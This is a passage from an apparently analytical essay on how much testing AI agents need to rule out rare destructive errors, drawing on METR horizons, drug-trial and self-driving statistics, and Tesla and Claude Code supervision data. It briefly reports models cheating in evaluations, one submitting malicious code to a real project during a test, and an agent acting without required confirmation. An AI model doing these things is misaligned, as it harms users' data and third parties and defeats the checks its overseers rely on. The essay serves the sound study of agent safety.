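For q = 0.8, the logarithm is 0.32, and the 27-hour horizon shrinks to about 8.7 hours. For q = 0.99, the logarithm is 0.0145, and the horizon shrinks to about 23 minutes.

Part of this can be checked, because METR also publishes 80 percent horizons. For GPT-5, METR reported horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Given the 50 percent horizon, Ord's model would predict 44 minutes at 80 percent. So by METR's estimate, GPT-5 failed more often on fairly short tasks than a constant hazard implies.

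METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. If a model with a 27-hour horizon had a curve shaped like GPT-5's, its horizons at high success rates would be much shorter than under Ord's model.

| Success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, curve shaped like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
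| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The figures below the first row aren't measurements in either column, and those in the last row are the least certain. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 80 percent figures aren't fully separate evidence either, because the same two-parameter curve produces both the 50 and 80 percent horizons. A model that improves on very hard tasks can therefore appear to get worse at 80 percent (METR, 2026).

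There is also direct evidence against a constant hazard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relationship between task length and difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Under Ord's model, cutting a 30-minute task to 3 minutes should remove about nine-tenths of the failures, but in Fithian's results it barely reduces them. The 23-minute figure falls within this range, so a short task is not necessarily a safe one.

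Task length also only partly explains which tasks an agent fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. Its success depended much more on the task than on chance, which helps users who can find out which tasks it handles reliably.

The 27-hour estimate is uncertain. METR warned in May that its older tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November figure comes from newer, harder ones. In March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls the underlying benchmark nearly saturated. The estimates also depend heavily on how long people need for each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness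 check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change how fast they double.

METR's tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and ordinary work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at agents doing the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that take a person two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

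If the hazard were constant, a half-life of three hours would put OpenAI's 80 percent horizon at about one hour. Ramez Naam, a critic of METR-based forecasts, finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that a forecast of 26.7 hours is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes. The forecast was reconstructed from a different index rather than measured by METR, and some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible for any agent. Still, like GPT-5's curve and Fithian's flat stretch, the internal data suggest that moving to shorter tasks improves an agent's success rate less than Ord's model predicts.

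Horizons also count every failure equally. A research agent that gives up after 20 hours wastes computing time, but a mail agent can do lasting damage in a task that takes a person one minute. Ord's model is a useful warning against reading "27 hours" as the length of job that a user can leave to an agent unsupervised, but a company can't use it to estimate how often its agent will delete something.

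### What an outsider can check

Few of these measurements are available for the products people use. Staufer and colleagues found gaps in the public information on 30 agents, affecting 56 percent of the safety fields in the index but only 17 percent of all 1,350 fields.

The researchers read public documents and did not test the agents, so a company with an empty field may have run tests without publishing the results. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. The count stops on December 31, 2025, before OpenAI launched Dots or Anthropic launched Duet, and there doesn't seem to be a newer one.

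Companies have begun to publish more about how agents perform in their own research. Naam credits OpenAI with setting the standard, says that Google is starting to follow, and criticizes Anthropic for publishing less. The published figures are welcome, but they describe experts using agents on research code, whereas someone choosing an email agent would need to know how often it sends a message to the wrong person.

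Published results for the underlying model can only partly substitute for testing the agent itself, because a model's reliability can depend on its tools, its instructions and what its software lets it do. In PocketOS's case, no score for Claude Opus 4.6 would have shown that a password with excessive permissions was stored in a file.

Outsiders can do some testing. METR runs each task six times and needs at least one to two weeks per model, partly because people have to check for runs in which the model cheated. A small firm could run a much smaller test by taking 30 of its own mail tasks and running each one five times on a copy of a mailbox, restoring the copy after every run. Suppose the agent completes 24 tasks in every run, four tasks in three of the five runs, and two tasks in none.

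- The success rate is 132 out of 150, or 88 percent.
- pass^5 is 24 out of 30, or 80 percent.
- Outcome consistency is (24 + 2 + 4 × 0.04)/30, or 0.87.

The list of tasks would help the firm more than the scores. The firm could keep the two hopeless tasks away from the agent and have someone check its work on the four unsteady ones. It should also reword some of the 24 good tasks and retest them, because an agent that succeeds at a task only 90 percent of the time will often succeed five times in a row. The firm would need to repeat the test periodically because the provider can change the model behind the product at any time. Even if the agent deleted nothing in 150 runs, the test would provide almost no evidence about an error that occurs once in 20,000 tasks.

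## Calculating how much testing rare, severe failures require

An agent that deletes something in one task out of 50, on average, still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 150 test runs without deleting anything (0.98^150). Ruling out rarer errors takes many more runs, and a simple formula gives the number.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes a destructive error with probability p in each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance of no errors in n tasks is

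(1 − p)^n

After a clean test, the 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug safety guidance calls for using it when nobody in the trials had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 1,500 patients had a certain side effect, it could still affect one patient in 500.

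To show that the hypothetical agent makes fewer than one destructive error per 20,000 tasks, its maker needs to run about 60,000 test tasks without a destructive error. If one occurs, the upper bound on the error rate rises to 4.74/n, where n is the number of test tasks, and the test needs about 95,000 tasks in total.

| Errors allowed | Test tasks needed | Error rate at which an agent passes 80% of the time |
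|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 1 in 115,000 |
| 2 | 126,000 | 1 in 82,000 |
| 5 | 210,000 | 1 in 54,000 |

An agent that only just meets the limit will nearly always fail these tests. To have a good chance of passing the shortest one, an agent needs an error rate below one-thirteenth of the limit. A longer test that allows a few errors is less likely to fail a good agent.

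The team has to choose the row before testing starts. If it plans for 60,000 tasks without an error but would extend the test to 95,000 after seeing one, an agent that makes exactly one error per 20,000 tasks on average has a 7.6 percent probability of passing instead of 5 percent.

The formula also covers only the errors that somebody notices. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the checks on an agent miss a fifth of its destructive errors, the team needs 75,000 clean tasks.

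The tasks also have to be independent. Running 600 tasks 100 times each gives 60,000 runs but covers only 600 situations. If one mailbox in 20,000 has a quirk that always causes a deletion, and each task uses a different mailbox, the test has a 3 percent chance of including such a mailbox. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports experiments in which a tool was set to fail at random, at rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. No failure occurred in any of 90 groups of 50 trials, but the groups at each rate shared a random seed, so the 4,500 trials probably repeated the same three sequences of 50.

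### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars a year before RAND's study of early release. It calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show they were at least as safe as American drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

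| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

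At the mileage in the last row, cars that really are 20 percent safer have an 80 percent chance of passing. With 5 billion miles, they would pass only half the time.

Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that keep these figures low. They treated the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 in 1994, and for the first row they assumed that the cars never kill anyone. They concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before release, and recommended adding simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence arrives. They expected some uncertainty to remain even with these measures.

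*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula. It hardly affects the 11-billion-mile figure, because the cars would cause about 100 deaths over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to be reasonably accurate.

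The difference between RAND's method and an exact calculation can matter for agents. Suppose people who handle their own mail and files make one destructive error per 20,000 tasks. By RAND's method, showing that an agent makes 20 percent fewer such errors would take about 2.5 million tasks. Showing that it makes half as many would take about 250,000 tasks by the same method, but about 390,000 by an exact calculation.

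### Where testing runs out

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter limits. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They imagine an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t0 hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

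t0/(t0 + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. For an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, it would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

By the same formula, an agent that has completed 60,000 tasks without a destructive error has an even chance of making at least one in the next 60,000. A million users, each giving it 20 tasks a week, would reach that number in about half an hour.

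Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than testing. A developer's record helps only a little. If its last five products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 6/7, or about 86 percent. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program, which may not match the program in its real surroundings. Combining such evidence with testing supports somewhat stronger claims, but they needed to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

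One proposed answer was to design the rest of the system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow engineers to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more safety had to get it from separate systems.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that much faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the automatic checks recognize a failure. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence a team can collect.

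### Testing the right mix of tasks

An operational profile lists the tasks and conditions a system will encounter in use and how often each occurs. A test with no failures supports claims only about a mix of tasks similar to the one tested.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a product will fail. A team should choose strange and difficult cases to find faults, but it needs cases in realistic proportions to estimate a failure rate. It can't estimate that rate by counting the faults it has fixed. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those prevents one failure every 50 years, whereas fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

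The mix of questions can greatly change the success rate. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. It would succeed 84 percent of the time for a user whose questions are four-fifths the easier kind, but only 62 percent of the time for a user with the opposite mix.

Summer Yue's small test inbox had this problem, and a hypothetical example shows how badly such a test can mislead. Suppose one task in 50 involves an inbox so large that the agent loses its instructions. The agent makes a destructive error in one of every 200 of those tasks, and in one of every 100,000 other tasks.

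| Test | Expected errors | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 tasks, all on small inboxes | 0.6 | 55% |
| 60,000 tasks in the real mix | 6.6 | 0.1% |
| 600 tasks, all on large inboxes | 3 | 5% |

A team that tests only small inboxes will probably see no errors and conclude that the agent is within its limit of one destructive error in 20,000 tasks. That is correct for small inboxes, but across the real mix of inbox sizes the agent makes one destructive error in about 9,100 tasks, and a user with a large inbox can expect five a year.

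A company that has not released its agent can only estimate the real mix of jobs people will give it. Records from chatbots and older agents help, but people may give a new agent jobs they never gave those systems. A small group of real users can supply better evidence.

### Fixing faults during the test

The calculations so far treat the agent as finished. In practice a team fixes faults as it finds them, so the error rate should fall during testing. The Crow-AMSAA model, which dates from US Army work in the 1970s, describes this with a curve for the total number of failures after t tasks:

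N(t) = a·t^b

The slope of the curve, a·b·t^(b−1), is the failure intensity, or how often the agent fails at that point. If b is 1, the fixes aren't helping, and if b is above 1, the agent is getting worse. At b = 0.5, the intensity is proportional to 1/√t, so it halves when exposure quadruples.

Suppose b is 0.5 and a team finds ten destructive errors in its first 10,000 tasks, which makes a equal to 0.1.

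| Tasks so far | Errors found so far | Current error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 160,000 | 40 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 20,000 |

Reducing this agent's error rate to one in 20,000 tasks takes a million tasks, while checking that an agent meets that rate takes 60,000 if its actual rate is already much lower.

A value of b near 0.5 is realistic for at least one program. In the test records Littlewood and Strigini give for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew 11.7-fold between the 40th and 130th failures. The estimated mean time to the next failure grew only 3.65-fold, close to the 3.4-fold the model predicts at b = 0.5. They found the same slowdown in other programs, which occurs because testing tends to find the common faults first.

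Bad fixes also don't show up in the smooth curve. A repair can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the one it removed, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except a long clean run afterwards. A team can use the growth curve to plan its testing, but should start counting the 60,000 clean tasks after the last change.

### After the model is replaced

Replacing the model inside an agent is a much bigger change than a fix. In Zhao's view, a reliability claim applies to one configuration, which includes the model, its instructions and its filters, and changing any of these can invalidate the claim. But discarding all the earlier evidence seems wasteful when the new model is probably better.

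*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates what such evidence is worth to a very cautious assessor. The assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. The calculation assumes the worst case consistent with both beliefs.

| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
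|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The first figure is high because the 1 percent and 10 percent doubts could add up to an 11 percent chance that the new system always fails. A few tests make that very unlikely. The figure then levels off at one in 1,000, because the assessor did not claim a lower failure rate than that for the old system. To support a limit of one in 20,000 this way, a company would need an equally strong claim about its old model.

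Even a change of surroundings can make old evidence much less valuable. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions, with 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, although the car is the same. This ratio depends on their assumptions, and they leave changes to the car's software for later work.

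*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) notes that uncertainty about the effect of changing a system often outweighs the evidence from the old one. This is likely to be true of agents, since a new model can affect every task. A company should expect to repeat most of its tests, though it can reuse the test mailboxes, hard cases and automatic checks, which may have been the expensive part.

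### Getting by with fewer trials

Several methods reduce the number of trials or make each one cheaper, but all of them rest on assumptions that may be wrong.

| Method | Effect for the invented agent | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated accounts | Still 60,000 tasks, but cheap ones that risk nobody's data | The simulation includes whatever causes errors in real accounts |
| Targeted hard cases | 600 large-inbox tasks do the work of 30,000 ordinary ones | The team knows which cases are hard and how common they are |
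| Forecasts from repeated runs | Perhaps a hundredth as many different tasks | The trend continues beyond the tasks tested |
| A 30-day undo | 15,600 clean tasks | The undo rescues 74 percent of destructive errors |
| No power to delete | No tests of deletion | The agent can't get that power some other way |

A team that tests targeted cases has to correct for how much more often they appear in its tests than in real use. If half of its test tasks use large inboxes but only one real task in 50 does, each error in a large inbox counts as one twenty-fifth of an error. This correction is standard in statistics, but it can't account for a hard case that nobody thought of.

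*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap. It builds on an estimate from Good and Turing, which uses the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once. If a team has seen six such kinds in 10,000 tasks, the chance that the next task brings an entirely new kind is about six in 10,000. Li and colleagues turn this estimate into an upper limit on that chance. A team can check the limit after every task and stop when it is low enough, without the second-chance problem of an extended test. They tried the method on records of real coding sessions. It assumes that the team can fix or plan for the kinds of failure it has already seen. It also gives minor new failures, such as a misplaced comma, the same weight as severe ones, such as a deleted database, unless the team decides to count only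 severe failures.

The forecasting method comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, in which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to respond harmfully to each of several hundred requests, including some where an ordinary test would show nothing wrong. They then extended the trend among the riskiest requests to predict the risk across a much larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This accuracy is useful for early warning, but for the invented agent a factor of ten is the difference between losing $2 million a week and losing $20 million. Most of these forecasts were about dangerous chemical and biological information, so the method may be more or less accurate at forecasting file deletions.

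The undo has the most practical advantage because a company can test it separately. If 26 percent of destructive errors still cause a permanent loss, the agent can make one destructive error per 5,200 tasks and stay within one permanent loss per 20,000 tasks. That share depends on the kinds of error the agent makes. By the rule of three, showing that the agent meets the 5,200-task limit takes 15,600 tasks without a destructive error. Restoring 3,000 deleted files without a failure would show that the undo itself fails less than once in 1,000 times, provided the files are as varied as real ones.

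Testers also have to isolate simulated accounts from real ones. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model with internet access submitted malicious code to a real software project.

### Whether these numbers make release impossible

A car company could object that no product would ever come out if it had to pass tests this long, and the objection is strong because 275 million miles take years to drive. It is weaker for agents, because an agent can work on thousands of copied mailboxes at once. If a simulated task costs 10 cents, 60,000 of them cost $6,000.

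Checking the results can cost far more than running the tasks. A program can compare a folder before and after a task and list every missing file, but a person may have to check whether an email went to the wrong Anna. At five minutes per task, checking 60,000 tasks would take 5,000 hours and cost $200,000 at $40 an hour. That is a tenth of what the invented agent's errors cost a million users and third parties in one week.

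The required number also depends on how much harm a failure does. The limits below are only illustrations, and the costs exclude human checking.

| Severity class | Limit | Clean tasks needed | Cost at 10 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Setback | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 |
| 3. Serious loss | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | $6,000 |
| 4. Serious injury or ruinous loss | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $3 million |

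Nuisances don't need this kind of test, since measuring an ordinary success rate is enough. Any company that expects a million users can afford the tests for setbacks and serious losses, though a volunteer project may not be able to.

In class 4, the objection is right about testing. A large company could pay the $3 million, but the 30 million simulated tasks would have to be realistic enough to include events that happen once in 10 million tasks, and nobody could check whether they were. Even an agent that met the limit could ruin two people a week among a million users. The company can still release the agent if it removes the agent's ability to do such damage, for example with a spending cap.

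## Checking whether users can supervise the agent: evidence from driver assistance

Many preview releases rely on users to catch errors that testing missed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms tell users to check what the agent does, and many consumer agents ask for approval before spending money. These safeguards work only if users notice errors in time.

Tesla's cars provide the longest public record of ordinary customers supervising an imperfect machine. In 2015 Tesla released Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and stay responsible. Engineers call this Level 2 driver assistance. In 2020 Tesla gave some customers a beta of Full Self-Driving, which also handles city streets. In 2024 it replaced "Beta" in the name with "(Supervised)", but the system is still Level 2. Much like someone supervising an AI agent, the driver has nothing to do for long periods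 and then has to notice a mistake and act.

### What drivers did before the crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, investigated Autopilot for almost three years. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot might have been on and excluded about half, mostly because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or there was too little data. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups.

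| Type of crash | Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path |
| Loss of grip | 145 | The car slid off a wet or slippery road |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver turned off the automatic steering, apparently without realizing it |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could work this out.

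| Hazard visible for | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. A car at 60 miles per hour covers 440 feet in that time, and an alert driver on a dry road can stop in about 300 feet. But in 82 percent of the 135 crashes where the records showed the driver's reaction, the driver did not brake or braked only in the last second.

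These drivers were risking their own lives, and they had passed Autopilot's attention checks. At the time, the checks mostly relied on detecting slight pressure on the steering wheel, so a driver could pass with a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. An "approve" button has the same weakness, because users can click it without reading the request.

The 82 percent figure comes only from crashes. A driver who saw a stopped truck and braked in time would not appear in the data, so the figure doesn't measure the share of hazards that drivers miss. NHTSA also couldn't establish Autopilot's crash rate, partly because Tesla does not learn of every crash. The investigation is good evidence of how supervision fails, but it doesn't show how often it fails or whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall.

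### Foreseeable misuse

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had paired weak driver monitoring with a system that gave drivers a lot of freedom. It called the result foreseeable misuse, meaning that the maker could have expected people to use the system against its instructions. Tesla told drivers to keep watching the road, but if a car steers itself well for hours and seldom checks on the driver, some drivers will stop watching. The company can predict this without knowing which drivers will stop.

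When a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its automatic steering, which can discourage drivers from getting involved. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. An agent would similarly discourage its user from stepping in if it abandoned a whole job whenever the user corrected one step.

In the crashes that followed accidental overrides, the automatic steering was off but the speed control was still on, so drivers may have thought that the car was still steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. Someone using a browser agent with several permission modes could similarly think that it will ask before each action when it is set to ask only once.

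In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update to improve the warnings and make it clearer when Autopilot was on. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types in updated cars. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many crashes the update prevented. More worrying, part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it, so the drivers who most need a stricter check are probably the least likely to have it on.

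### Glare, fog and dust

A second problem with Full Self-Driving is that even a careful driver may not know when the system needs help. In 2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It added software to detect when the cameras' view was poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it knew of nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not recognize the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla started work on an improvement in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. By Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine incidents.

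A driver can see that the sun is low without knowing that it has blinded the car's cameras. Similarly, Summer Yue could not tell that her agent's summary had left out her instruction to ask first.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked why a 2024 update changed the warning about poor visibility from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked which kinds of misuse Tesla considered during development and what the company did about each.

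NHTSA also asked about 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. When a driver asked on X whether the latest version allowed texting at the wheel, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso and leaning back out of reach of the steering wheel. These were questions rather than findings, and Tesla had until August 12 to answer. Still, a company that relies on its customers' attention as a safeguard weakens that safeguard when it advertises that they can do something else.

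### Evidence in Tesla's favor

Tesla has fixed some faults after release, as supporters of early release would hope. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Teslas that braked for no apparent reason, after 354 complaints in nine months. It closed the inquiry more than four years later, in July 2026, after Tesla had issued software updates. But drivers were exposed to the fault until an update reached them.

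Drivers also sometimes blame the system for their own mistakes. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on. Federal crash investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). His account alone would have led them to blame the system. NHTSA similarly attributed 165 of the 956 crashes in its Autopilot review to another vehicle. Anyone who investigates an agent's errors will need its logs as well as the user's account.

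Trained drivers can also fail to supervise a self-driving car, which is strong evidence that Tesla's remaining problem is not just careless customers. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was paying a safety driver to watch the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, found that the driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards a phone. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing how it classified her. The driver looked up about one second before the car hit her.

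Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings of its safety drivers. So training and a salary are not enough when the job is to watch a machine that is nearly always right. Many preview agents rely on untrained people who want to spend their time on other things.

### What a name can do

NHTSA criticized the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Other carmakers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, surveyed about 2,000 American drivers on five Level 2 systems, giving them only the names. For Autopilot, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other names, 33 percent or fewer thought so.

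The respondents may have recognized Autopilot from the news, so the name alone may not fully explain their answers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided this problem in an experiment by inventing two names for one real system. People who were told about "AutonoDrive" expected more of it than people who were told about "DriveAssist", and were more willing to do other things while using it. But the AutonoDrive briefing also stressed what the system could do, while the DriveAssist briefing stressed its limits, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the briefing.

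Drivers can also overtrust a system with a cautious name. In a 2022 Insurance Institute survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, 53 percent of General Motors' Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its advertising showed them doing so. This may affect drivers more than the name does.

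Musk wrote in 2016 that Tesla called Autopilot a beta to reduce complacency, and that every version first went through extensive internal testing. The idea is reasonable, but there seems to be no good test of whether the label made drivers more careful. Drivers see the word when they turn the feature on and then see the car steer correctly hundreds of times, so any effect probably fades. The effect of calling an agent a "research preview" probably fades in the same way, and the label doesn't tell users which actions to check.

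Misleading names can cost companies money. Tesla buyers are pursuing a class action over the company's self-driving promises. Tesla has asked an appeals court to break up the class, arguing that nobody has shown that all its members saw the statement in question (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*).

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known lawsuit over Autopilot concerns who is to blame when a driver stops supervising the car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

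In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a bystander's death and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla's marketing had come up before the trial. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video, staged by Tesla, that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

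A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, which represents businesses, argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation objects in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury put most of the blame on the driver, and that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. Three state attorneys general want the court to throw out the verdict or cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, or about $129 million, arguing that awards this large discourage useful inventions.

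The punitive damages may well shrink. The 33 percent share of the blame is more relevant to agents, because the jury assigned it to Autopilot's maker even though McGee had plainly broken the rules for using the system. This is one verdict about a death, and a court might treat a lost folder very differently. But it shows that telling users to supervise will not always protect a company when users predictably fail to do so.

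### Approving 97 percent of requests

Companies already depend heavily on people to check agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

The best data on how well users supervise agents come from Claude Code, which used to ask users by default to approve each action. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate doesn't by itself show poor supervision, because most commands are harmless. If one in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect supervisor would approve 99 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them, so they do read some of what they are shown, although they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

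Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which software reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The software blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused six of the 116 it missed, but would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the software's. So people mostly caught the dangers that the software also caught, and adding a human check would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

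The testers were working on a study project and had nothing of their own to lose, so real users might be more careful, but the testers also knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also making the case for a change to its product. Still, the experiment was large and simple, and none of these concerns seems big enough to explain a gap between 14 and 89 percent.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

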